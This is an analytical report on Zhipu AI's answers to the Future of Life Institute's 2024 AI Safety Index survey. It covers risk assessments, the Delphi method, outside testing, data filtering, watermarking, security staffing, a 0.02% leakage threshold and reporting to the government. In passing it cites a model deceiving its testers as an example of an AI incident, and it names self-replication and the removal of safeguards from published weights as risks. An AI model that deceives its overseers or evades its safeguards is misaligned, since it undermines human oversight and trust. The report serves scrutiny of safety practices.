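# Zhipu AI's Answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2024 Safety Survey

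## What was the survey, and who answered it?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) is a report card on the safety practices of six companies that build general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published the index on 11 December 2024, and Hardin (2024) announced it in *AI Safety Index Released* as FLI's first scorecard of leading AI companies. Most of the evidence came from public documents, but FLI also sent the companies a survey of 85 questions. Two of the six companies filled it in, xAI, which is Elon Musk's AI company, and Zhipu AI, which develops language models in Beijing. FLI printed their answers, question by question, at the back of the index.

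### Zhipu in 2024

Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* traces Zhipu to the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department, where the company's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor. Zhipu was founded in June 2019, and its main product is GLM (General Language Model), a family of large language models. It took the registered name Knowledge Atlas Technology in March 2025 and began to call itself Z.ai abroad in the same year. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* puts 2024 revenue at RMB 312.4 million, research and development spending at seven times as much (RMB 2,195.4 million) and the loss at RMB 2,958.0 million. Installing models on customers' own infrastructure brought in 84.5% of that revenue, and cloud services brought in the rest. The company had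 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025.

Zhipu was a private start-up when it answered FLI's survey, more than a year away from the disclosure duties of a listed company. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, called this the first stock-market listing of a large-model developer anywhere, and Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) put the company's value that day at about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion).

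The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose companies that it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025. It said it also included Zhipu to make the index representative of leading companies globally. Zhipu was the only Chinese company of the six. Its flagship model, GLM-4, had the lowest score of the six on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. GLM-4 scored 1,234 on 1 November 2024, compared with 1,300 for the top model, OpenAI's o1-preview. With only one Chinese company included, the index provides a good deal of information about Zhipu but very little about Chinese developers as a group.

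### The 85 questions

The survey had seven parts. The last question in each part is an empty box for comments, which leaves 78 questions of substance.

| Part | Questions | Example of what FLI asked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1–12 | How often do outside testers try to break into the systems on which models run? |
| Governance | 13–26 | Do board members hold a financial stake in the company? |
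| Transparency | 27–36 | Does the company tell the government about large upcoming training runs? |
| Risk Assessment | 37–47 | Which outside organisations tested the best model for dangerous capabilities? |
| Risk Mitigation | 48–62 | What share of the technical staff works on a safety team? |
| Current Harms | 63–73 | Does the chatbot's default setting let the company train on what users type? |
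| Existential Safety | 74–85 | What is the plan for aligning AI that greatly exceeds human ability? |

The form of a question largely determined how much a company had to reveal. Many questions allowed only yes or no. Others offered a list of options to tick, or a grid for rating, for example, the company's concern about each of eleven harms. A few required a number. The open questions could be demanding. In question 20, FLI asked companies to describe any internal body that reviews decisions to release a model, including its responsibilities, powers, legal structure, appointments, decision processes, resources and reporting lines. FLI tried to limit the burden on companies and let them paste in a web link instead of writing an answer.

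The questions cover different times. Question 1 is about cybersecurity staff in February 2024, questions 3 and 4 are about security tests during 2023, and several others are about the situation when the company filled in the form. FLI did not date the answers, but the company must have given them by 27 November 2024, when FLI stopped collecting evidence.

### From a ticked box to a grade

The index grades companies separately in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety Strategy, Governance & Accountability, and Transparency & Communication. FLI divided these into 42 indicators. An indicator is one thing to look up about every company, such as whether it pays outsiders who report flaws in its models. Governance & Accountability has ten indicators, and Existential Safety Strategy has only four. FLI kept indicators that academics and policymakers widely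 recognise and for which the evidence could show differences between companies. It left out precautions for which the evidence could not show such differences, so the index does not cover everything a company does.

FLI gathered evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024 and entered it in grading sheets, tables with a column for each company. Carbon emissions, one small item, illustrates every step from the survey to a grade.

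Question 69 asked whether the company "rigorously" assesses its carbon footprint. Question 70 asked whether it fully offsets that footprint by donating to projects that capture or reduce emissions. Both allowed only yes or no, and Zhipu answered yes to the first and no to the second. The Future of Life Institute entered "Partial" in the carbon offsets row of its Current Harms grading sheet and wrote that Zhipu rigorously assesses its footprint but does not fully offset it. It tagged the entry "Index Survey", the label it used for anything a company reported through the questionnaire.

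The adverb came from FLI. Zhipu gave no tonnage, described no method and did not name who did the measuring, because it was not asked to. A tick-box question of this kind already contains the detail, and a company that ticks "yes" affirms all of it. In the grading sheet, the question then becomes a statement about the company. The sheets link to public evidence so that readers can check it, but an entry tagged as coming from the survey often rests only on the company's answer.

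The sheets went to seven reviewers: Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, Stuart Russell and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode Justice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), a web summary of the project, the reviewers were volunteers, and FLI sought them mainly in academia to reduce conflicts of interest.

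The reviewers also received the survey responses, so they could consider answers that did not appear on the grading sheets. This matters most for cybersecurity, which is the subject of the survey's first twelve questions but has no domain in the index. None of the survey-tagged entries in Zhipu's column comes from those questions.

Each reviewer gave a single letter grade for a whole domain. FLI supplied a scale for every domain and asked reviewers to grade against it, not just rank the six companies. In Current Harms, for example, an A meant that products and practices create no meaningful risk to the public, and an F meant that the products are outright harmful. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit and use outside knowledge. FLI picked one group of reviewers for Existential Safety Strategy and another for Current Harms. It invited everyone to grade the other domains, though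 some kept to the subjects they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders.

FLI then converted the letter grades to numbers on the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged them. The index gives the averages (Zhipu's overall grade was a D) and summarises the reviewers' comments, but it does not include the individual letter grades. The indicators also had no fixed weights, so nobody outside the process can work out how much the carbon answer, or any other single answer, affected Zhipu's grade.

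### Who replied

Only Zhipu and xAI answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to share anything. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed the substance of the emails in the same appendix as the survey answers. Meta listed five items, including the research paper on its Llama 3 models. Anthropic sent more than a dozen links, starting with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. Google DeepMind sorted its links roughly by the survey's headings and added interviews with two of its founders. FLI lowered the grades of all four companies in one domain because they had not engaged with the questions.

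FLI could fill in parts of a company's column even if the company didn't reply to the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published long accounts of their safety tests, and FLI could fill most rows from those. For Zhipu, it listed only a single page of safety evaluations in the GLM-4 paper, so it had to rely much more on the survey.

Only xAI and Zhipu answered the survey. xAI's answers are chatty and partly in the first person. When asked about an internal audit team, the respondent, "Dan", wrote that he looks around and goes to various meetings. The grading sheet names xAI's safety adviser as Dan Hendrycks. Zhipu's answers are short and impersonal, with nothing to indicate who wrote them.

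As far as the index shows, FLI did not audit Zhipu's answers. The index describes how FLI collected evidence and how the reviewers graded it, but mentions no step at which anyone asked Zhipu for documents or tested an answer. The closest thing to a check is a remark on the grading sheet that FLI had found no public information about the watermarks Zhipu reported using. FLI did label and publish the survey material so that others could see which facts rest on a company's word. A "yes" from Zhipu is therefore good evidence of what it was willing to state in public in 2024, but establishing whether the practice existed and how well it worked requires other evidence.

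### How to read the printed answers

The answers are in Appendix C of the index, in a table with five columns: question number, question text, sub-question or unit, Zhipu's answer and xAI's answer. Where a row has two answers, Zhipu's comes first. The carbon example shows why it is worth reading the full text of each question.

For questions with options to tick, the report's table gives the wording of each option in the third column and repeats it under any company that ticked it. In a plain-text copy, an option therefore appears once if neither company ticked it, twice if one did, and three times if both did. In question 75, on the companies' goals, building AI that can do most human intellectual tasks appears three times, so both companies ticked it. Building AI that greatly exceeds human ability appears twice, so one company ticked it, but readers can't tell which from the text alone.

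The same problem arises wherever only one company answered, because a plain-text copy drops the empty cell and the remaining answer could belong to either column. The grading sheet often shows whose answer it is. Question 65, on how many researchers work on better watermarks, has a single "5" beside it, and the sheet lists five such researchers for Zhipu. The sheet doesn't help with other rows, such as Question 80, which asks how concerned the company is that its AI will cause various catastrophes, including human extinction. It has one set of answers, most of them "Very concerned". A link to an xAI blog post a few rows earlier suggests that xAI filled in this part of the form, but that is too little evidence for attributing such a strong statement. Anyone who wants to attribute it can check FLI's original page layout, which shows the column.

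An empty cell doesn't mean that Zhipu answered "no". The "NO" it wrote in the comment box at the end of the governance part can only mean that the company had nothing to add. For some questions Zhipu wrote "Not convenient to disclose", which leaves open whether the practice exists.

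## What did Zhipu say about assessing and testing its models?

Zhipu answered most of the questions about risk assessment in only a word or two. As with the carbon question, much of what it seems to claim comes from FLI's wording.

### Before and during training

In question 39, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked whether the company conducts "comprehensive pre-training risk assessments", which are studies of a model's likely risks before it is trained. FLI said such a study should forecast dangerous capabilities and list the particular model's foreseeable harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society. These include deliberate misuse and what could happen if someone stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies could only answer yes or no. Zhipu chose yes and xAI chose no.

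FLI then wrote on the grading sheet that Zhipu's assessments "include forecasts of dangerous capabilities". Zhipu never mentioned a forecast. It also didn't name any model it had assessed, any capability it had forecast or any harm on its list, and it left the comment box blank. In the same row, FLI recorded that Google DeepMind had worked with professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when dangerous capabilities would arise, and linked to the paper. Readers can therefore check DeepMind's entry but not Zhipu's, although the two look about equally strong on the sheet.

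Zhipu ticked none of the three approaches to risk management listed in question 37: the international standard ISO 31000, the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and the "three lines" model of corporate oversight. However, FLI's list included no Chinese standard. In answer to question 28, Zhipu said that it does not share its pre-training assessments with the government before large training runs, and nothing in the survey suggests that anyone else outside the company has read one.

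In question 44, FLI asked whether the company tests its models during training for early signs of capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, how often and how broadly it does this, and whether it fine-tunes models (trains them further on a narrow task) to bring those capabilities out. Zhipu replied "Not convenient to disclose", and gave the same reply to question 46, on repeating risk assessments after release. Tests during training are an obvious way to check a forecast, so a company that makes such forecasts should have had something to say about them. Zhipu may have had commercial reasons for not answering. Still, it affirmed a demanding practice by ticking a box but declined to give the description FLI asked for.

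### The Delphi process

Zhipu also answered yes to question 40, which asked whether it works with independent experts "to conduct full Delphi processes" when assessing the risks of large development or deployment decisions.

Delphi is a way of pooling expert judgement without a face-to-face debate. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an early experiment with it at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The method works roughly like this:

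1. An organiser chooses the experts and sends them all the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually a statistical one, without saying who gave which answer.
4. The experts answer again, and the organiser can repeat the cycle.
5. The organiser reports the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the median.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer as the method's basic features. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider them.

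As an invented example, suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new model would enable an unskilled criminal to carry out a specific cyberattack.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 5–20% |
| Round 2 | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 30% | 12% | 8–18% |

After the first round, the organiser asks A and E to explain their estimates. A writes that the model still fails at one essential step of the attack. E writes that criminals could remove the model's safeguards, which the others had not considered. Everyone reads both arguments and then makes a new estimate. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates shrinks from 58 percentage points to 25, and the median rises slightly.

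Dalkey found that opinions converged like this in most cases. The group could still be wrong, since all five experts could be drifting towards 12% when the true figure is 40%. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that it might be useful only as an informal exercise. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends Delphi for questions that only specialists can answer, but says the results can support only a claim about expert consensus.

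Researchers have since adapted the method to AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert first studies a model of the risk, then estimates every quantity in it at several levels of AI capability and gives written reasons. The group then discusses its main disagreements, everyone makes a second estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates. The experts don't have to agree, or even change their first estimates.

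This procedure is a lot of work and takes weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used it with nine cybersecurity experts. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, had ten risk factors and five levels of capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with an uncertainty range and a reason for every estimate.

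A company that had done this would have plenty to report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, gives the dates of the rounds, the rating scales and the feedback that participants received. It also defines consensus for some of its ratings: at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Zhipu's "Yes" came with none of the following:

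- who the experts were, how many took part and what made them independent
- which model or decision they considered, and which risks
- how many rounds there were, and what made the organiser stop
- what the experts concluded, where they still disagreed and whether Zhipu changed anything as a result.

FLI did not ask for these details, and a company might reasonably keep its internal risk estimates private, so the gaps don't suggest that Zhipu answered falsely. But its answer could describe anything from a study lasting months to two rounds of emailed questionnaires. FLI also entered the answer under "Pre-deployment external safety testing", which seems generous because experts in a Delphi process estimate risks and can do so without using the model.

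### Hours with experts

In question 42, FLI asked whether the company had consulted "top-level domain experts" on whether its most capable models increase risks to society. For each of six areas, the company could answer no, yes for under 200 hours, or yes for over 200 hours. The table compares Zhipu's answers with FLI's entries on the grading sheet for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm.

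| Area | Expert consultation, according to Zhipu | Dangerous capability evaluation, according to FLI's sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and political influence | Over 200 hours | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Under 200 hours | Yes |
| Discrimination against marginalised groups | Under 200 hours | Not listed |
| Biological weapons | No | No |
| Chemical weapons | No | Not listed |
| Autonomy, such as self-replication and deception | No | No |

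The brackets are so wide that "under 200 hours" could mean one afternoon, and FLI did not specify a period or say whether to add up the time of all the experts. If nine experts each make 50 estimates twice, as in the ransomware study, they produce 900 estimates, and 200 hours of expert time would allow about 13 minutes for each. So Zhipu's consultation on cyberattacks could have included one careful Delphi study of one scenario, but probably not much more.

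The three "No" answers are more informative, partly because Zhipu had little to gain from them. Unless these answers contradict its yes to the Delphi question, Zhipu's Delphi panels did not give it top-level advice on biological weapons, chemical weapons or autonomy. Likewise, if its forecasts of dangerous capabilities covered these areas, Zhipu made them without such advice.

This is a serious gap for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological risk must reason about attacks that have never happened. Estimates of how much AI would help an attacker therefore depend heavily on Delphi-style panels, and the paper recommends that those panels include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence. Zhipu said it had consulted no such specialists.

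Zhipu did not argue that GLM-4 was too weak for this to matter, though xAI gave a version of that defence in question 44, where it wrote that its models were not at the frontier. *ChatGLM*, the paper on GLM-4 (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reports that GLM-4 scored 39.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and that the original GPT-4 scored 35.7. The score shows that GLM-4 knew enough science to make it worth asking whether the model could help someone make a weapon, though GPQA doesn't measure that ability. FLI recorded evaluations of biological risk for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

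### The safety tests in the GLM-4 paper

Question 42 isn't enough to support FLI's two "Yes" entries, for cyberattacks and persuasion, because a company can consult an expert without testing anything. FLI gave the survey and the GLM-4 paper as its sources for Zhipu's entries.

The paper reports results from one safety test, SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories: mental health, physical health, ethics, illegal activities, offensive behaviour, unfair or biased treatment, and harm to people's privacy or property. *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu's paper on a later model, puts the full set at 11,435 questions in Chinese and English. For GLM-4, Zhipu used only the Chinese questions and removed highly sensitive ones that tend to be censored. It removed them so that differences between companies' content filters wouldn't distort the comparison, but as a result we can learn little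 from the scores about the most sensitive topics.

GLM-4 scored 87.2 overall, close to Claude 3 Opus at 87.5 and a little below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 89.7. Its lowest category score was 66.0 for unfairness and bias, the same as Claude 3 Opus. Three versions of GPT-4 scored between 73.3 and 75.0 in that category.

No category covers cyberattacks or persuasion, and the category on illegal activities tests basic knowledge of the law. The multiple-choice format is also a limitation, because it tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, which is much weaker evidence of what the model would write for someone who wanted help with an attack.

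Zeng and colleagues also describe an internal red team that keeps asking the model tricky questions to provoke unsafe answers. Zhipu collects the harmful answers, has people improve them, and uses the results for further training. This is a sensible way to make a chatbot safer. The questions may have covered cyberattacks or persuasion, but the paper doesn't give the team's size, the topics it tried or how often it succeeded.

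The two "Yes" entries must therefore be based on the survey. FLI may have counted expert consultation as evaluation, since its entries match Zhipu's answers to question 42 wherever the two lists overlap. It may instead have relied on Zhipu's answer about an outside tester. Neither answer describes a test of cyberattack or persuasion skills, so the entries look too generous. The reviewers still considered Zhipu's efforts less comprehensive than those of the leading companies and gave it a D+ for Risk Assessment.

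Zhipu continued to use SafetyBench after the survey. In the GLM-4.5 paper, the company reported an overall score of 89.87 and named unfairness and bias as an area to improve.

### The outside tester

In question 43, FLI asked whether independent organisations had assessed the company's most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. It also asked for their names and how much access they had, for example whether they could fine-tune the model or use it without safety filters. Zhipu's whole answer was "Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology Co., Ltd". Zhipu did not say how much access the firm had, or what it had tested or found.

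Access matters because a tester who can only use the filtered product is testing the filters along with the model. But someone who has the weights can get around the filters or train the safeguards away. This was a practical concern for Zhipu because it had published the weights of GLM-4-9B, a smaller model with the same later stages of training as GLM-4. By comparison, FLI recorded that Google DeepMind's outside testers could turn off safety filters and had several weeks with the model.

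The firm is hard to identify. Its name suggests a link to NetEase, which NetEase's *Corporate Profile* describes as an internet and game services provider. NetEase also has a content-moderation business called Yidun. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that Yidun had launched a large AI model for detecting material such as pornography and illegal advertising. That work would fit what Zhipu described, but it is unclear what Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology does or whether it has any connection with Yidun. The English name may also be a loose translation of a registered Chinese one.

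If the firm does moderate content, its assessment may have mostly checked for prohibited or offensive output. That would be useful, but FLI had asked about dangerous capabilities. Content moderators have no obvious expertise in testing whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or copy itself to another computer.

### Removing harmful training data

In its answer to question 57, Zhipu named the same firm as the outside auditor of its training data. Using one company for both jobs weakens both checks. If the firm missed harmful material in the data and later found the model repeating it, a thorough test report would expose the firm's own mistake. Zhipu named no second firm that could have caught such an error.

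The audit concerned the types of data in question 56, where FLI asked what the company removes before training large models. Zhipu ticked all eight options:

- detailed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- instructions for cyberattacks
- hateful or discriminatory content
- advice or encouragement for self-harm
- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- information that identifies individuals
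- detailed information about bombs and other means of terrorism.

The GLM-4 paper provides some independent support for this answer, because Zhipu published it for other purposes. According to Zeng and colleagues, Zhipu removed web pages on a blacklist and text containing sensitive keywords. At a later stage of training, it also checked each sample for safety and removed any that posed potential risks. Zeng and colleagues don't list the keywords or sites, or say how much text Zhipu removed from a collection of about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

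Keyword filters work better for some of the eight categories than for others. Graphic sexual content tends to use recognisable words, but detailed instructions for growing a pathogen may use the same vocabulary as an ordinary microbiology paper, so a filter would either let them through or remove a lot of legitimate science. Zhipu's tick for weapons information is therefore harder to trust than its tick for sexual content, especially as it had consulted no experts on biological or chemical weapons who could have told it what to look for.

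Chinese developers have guidance on filtering besides FLI's list. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese national standard translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, covers procedures for keeping personal information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission to use it. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are. The standard makes it more plausible that Zhipu filtered its data in some way, but doesn't show how well the filtering worked.

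Zhipu also answered yes to question 61, on whether it had used "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge from its flagship model before release. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, and could remove material that the filters had missed. Zeng and colleagues do not mention unlearning in their account of how Zhipu made GLM-4 safer, and Zhipu did not tell FLI what knowledge it had removed or how it had checked that the knowledge was gone.

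## What did it say about watermarks, staff and government reporting, and what did it withhold?

By 2024, Chinese regulators already had rules on watermarks, security staff and contact with the authorities. We can use those rules to help judge Zhipu's answers on these subjects, which otherwise rest on the company's word. Where a rule already required a practice, a "yes" is easier to believe, but we learn less from it about Zhipu in particular.

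### Watermarks

In question 64, FLI asked whether the company watermarks its outputs to identify them as AI-generated. Companies could answer no, yes for images and video, or yes for everything. Zhipu chose "Yes, for all AI outputs", and in question 65 it reported five full-time researchers working on more robust watermarking methods. Among the other companies on FLI's grading sheet, only Google DeepMind had a system as broad, SynthID, which marks text, images and video. OpenAI added metadata to images. FLI could link to a public description of SynthID but not of Zhipu's watermarks.

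"All AI outputs" is a bold answer because text is much harder to mark than images. Software can mark an image by writing a note in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the picture) or by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. Metadata is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot, but a good pixel mark can survive that. Text copied out of a chat window has no metadata and no fine detail that software could change unnoticed, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words.

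One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word and nudge the model towards one half. In 200 words written by a person, about 100 would come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations too high, so someone with the key could be nearly certain that the text came from the model. In a 20-word reply, the same proportion (14 words) is less than two standard deviations above chance, so it is weak evidence. Paraphrasing or translating the text also weakens the watermark.

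Zhipu didn't say what kind of mark it used, and it may have meant something simpler. China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, require companies offering AI-generated content to add technical marks that don't interfere with use. Companies must also add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public, including in chat and writing services that imitate a person. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* mentions a practice guide on labelling that also predates Zhipu's answers.

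Later Chinese rules allow simple labels for AI-generated text. Under the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, a company can put a notice at the start, middle or end of a text, or beside it on the screen. Files must carry a hidden metadata label with the company's name or code and a reference number, but the government only encourages digital watermarks. Users can ask for output without the visible label if the service agreement makes them responsible for labelling it, and the company must then keep logs for at least six months. A mandatory national standard, which Geopolitechs published in English as *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, covers the methods for both kinds of label.

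So Zhipu's answer is credible in a modest sense. It already had to mark chatbot output in 2024, so it could honestly tick "all" if it counted an "AI-generated" notice as a watermark. But a notice beside the text is lost when someone copies the text, as a fraudster or propagandist would. The five researchers are more interesting, because none of these rules requires a company to develop stronger marks. Zhipu didn't say what they had achieved.

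The answer also can't cover models that other people run. Besides GLM-4-9B, FLI's sheet lists a speech model, GLM-4-Voice, whose weights Zhipu had published. Anyone who runs these models on their own computer can leave out the labels that Zhipu adds in its service, unless Zhipu has trained a mark into the model.

An outsider could check Zhipu's visible notices and file metadata by generating a few samples in its app. To look for a watermark in the choice of words, they would need Zhipu's key or a detector that uses it.

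### Fifty security staff

In question 1, FLI asked how many experts had been working on cybersecurity for frontier AI in February 2024. Zhipu answered 50 and xAI answered 0. On its own, 50 suggests a strong defence against hackers who want to steal model weights. But in question 48, on safety teams, Zhipu described an "Information Security Center" of 50 people and broke the number down:

| Work | People |
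|---|---|
| Content security (controlling risks in what the models output) | 48 |
| Monitoring the network and managing vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Complying with security regulations | 1 |

If these are the same 50 people, as the matching totals suggest, only one or two of them did what FLI meant by cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as a translator's note points out in the English version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Zhipu may have counted everyone who worked on either, without intending to mislead anyone.

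The other cybersecurity answers also suggest a fairly small operation. Zhipu reported a 2023 budget of RMB 200,000 (about $28,000) for penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into a company's systems. It said it held one every quarter, so each would have cost about RMB 50,000. Five employees spent a total of four weeks on internal tests. Zhipu reported certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and said it required multifactor authentication and regular security training for all staff. It did not require physical security keys or password managers.

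Zhipu said 5% of its technical staff worked on safety teams. If that 5% includes all 50 people, Zhipu had about 1,000 technical staff. That seems high, because its entire permanent staff was only slightly larger at the end of 2025. The 5% may be a rough guess, or it may leave out some of the content moderators.

Zhipu listed no team for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or for testing dangerous capabilities, although FLI had given alignment and red-teaming as examples. Some of the 48 may do such work, since the GLM-4 paper describes an internal red team. When FLI asked how safety teams influence the company, for example through a veto, Zhipu described a "Security Compliance and Technical Support Committee" made up of its managers, with a working group that promotes information security, but didn't mention a veto.

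### The 0.02% leakage rate

Zhipu gave its only numerical risk threshold in answer to question 38, where FLI asked whether the company decides in advance how much risk it will tolerate. Under "Content security", Zhipu wrote "Zero bottom line leakage, other leakage rate of 0.02%, no regulatory public notification".

"Leakage" here probably means prohibited output that gets past the filters, rather than stolen data. On this reading, Zhipu tolerates no leaks of the worst material and no public reprimand from a regulator, but accepts a 0.02% leakage rate for other prohibited material. Zhipu didn't define its terms, so this reading is inferred from the heading and the size of the content security team.

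The TC260 standard makes the inference more plausible. It defines a "sampling qualified rate", the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed safety risks, so regulators and companies were already measuring content in a similar way. Zhipu helped draft the standard. One of the individual drafters is named Wang Xiaochen, and Zhipu gave FLI the name "xiaochen wang" for its chief information security officer, though they could be different people. But "sampling qualified rate" is a different term from "leakage rate", and its definition doesn't confirm what Zhipu meant.

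The 0.02% figure is also hard to use because Zhipu didn't say what it is a percentage of. Suppose Zhipu's models produce a million answers, and 10,000 of them would be prohibited without a filter. Then 200 prohibited answers get through if the figure refers to all answers, but only 2 if it refers to the prohibited ones. Zhipu also didn't say whether 0.02% was a target or a measured result.

A leakage rate is a reasonable measure for insults or pornography, where a few failures do limited harm, but a poor one for weapons instructions, because a single answer to the wrong person could do more harm than thousands of insults. Zhipu may count such instructions as "bottom line" material, but it didn't say so. Zhipu also can't use the rate to judge when a new model is too dangerous to release. TC260 asks companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the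 use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Zhipu gave no threshold for any of these.

### What Zhipu tells the government

Zhipu described itself as fairly open with the authorities, whereas xAI answered no to nearly all the same questions. The main Chinese rules at the time were the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that a company hasn't turned into a public service. The table lists Zhipu's answers alongside these rules.

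| What FLI asked about | Zhipu's answer | Duty under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing large training runs | Yes | None |
| Sharing risk assessments before training | No | None |
| Sharing risk assessments before release | Yes, with details of all safety tests and reasons for accepting the remaining risks | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion |
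| Giving officials free access to the best models | Yes | Technical and data support during inspections |
| Reporting security breaches | Yes, but not near misses | No specific clause; broader laws cover cybersecurity |
| Sharing intelligence on cyber threats | Yes, with the government only | None |
| Reporting AI incidents | Yes | Reporting illegal content and illegal use |

The overlap is greatest for assessments before release. TC260's standard calls for companies to submit a safety assessment report when they file. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, compares the process to licensing. The company tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Developers registered 238 systems this way in 2024. So Zhipu's "yes" describes something any developer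 of a public chatbot in China had to do.

The process also has a narrow focus. According to Concordia AI, it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a regulator could know in detail how a model answers political questions without knowing much about whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

Zhipu's answer on training runs is the most surprising in the table. Under the Interim Measures, a company can train a model of any size without telling anyone, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. If Zhipu gave advance notice, it went further than these rules required, but it may have been thinking of the filing process, which comes later. Zhipu didn't name any authority it had notified. Since it kept its pre-training assessments to itself, any officials it notified would have learned that a run was coming but not what risks Zhipu expected.

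Zhipu also claimed to do more about incidents than the Interim Measures require. The measures cover illegal content and illegal use, while FLI had asked about adverse events and near misses of any kind involving frontier models. A model that deceived its testers, for example, might break no law but would still be an incident by FLI's definition. Zhipu also said that it monitors users, restricts harmful answers and bans accounts used for harmful purposes. Most of this was already required by the deep synthesis provisions, under which companies must review user inputs and model outputs and act against users who break the law.

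Little of this information reaches the public. Zhipu said it had published no explanation of its governance and made no public commitments about the safety tests it would run before a release. It also said it did not give independent safety researchers free or cheap access to its best models.

### Governance and user data

All of Zhipu's directors held a financial stake in the company. FLI's grading sheet said the board had no independent members, although FLI had asked only about financial stakes. Directors with a stake can still disagree with management, but they all stand to lose money if the company delays a profitable model for safety reasons.

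Zhipu answered "Director, CEO, VP" when asked to name the members of any formal risk committee on its board. These are job titles rather than names, and at least two belong to people who run the company. A board's risk committee is normally meant to question management, so a chief executive who sits on it helps oversee their own decisions. Zhipu also said it had no chief risk officer and no internal audit team to check how well its risk management worked.

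Zhipu answered "NO" when asked whether any internal body reviews decisions to release highly capable models, and it identified nobody whose job was to stop a dangerous release. This is odd, because the deep synthesis provisions require companies to have systems for reviewing their algorithms and for science ethics reviews. Zhipu may have had such systems without giving them a say over releases, or the risk committee may have discussed releases informally.

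The arrangements for whistleblowers look better. Zhipu said that it worked with an outside firm that provides whistleblower protection, and that current and former employees could anonymously raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It didn't tick the box for agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company. But it didn't tick the box for a comprehensive whistleblower policy either. FLI's description of such a policy included assurances against retaliation, so an employee could apparently report a problem without any written promise of protection.

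Zhipu said that its chatbot's default settings don't allow training on what users type. This fits TC260's standard, which requires a company to have records of users' permission before training on their input. FLI described the answer slightly differently in its grading sheet, writing that Zhipu does not record user interactions to improve the service, but Zhipu had answered only about training. The answer does not imply that Zhipu deletes users' conversations, since a company that monitors conversations for misuse has to process them, and the Interim Measures require it to keep records of illegal use.

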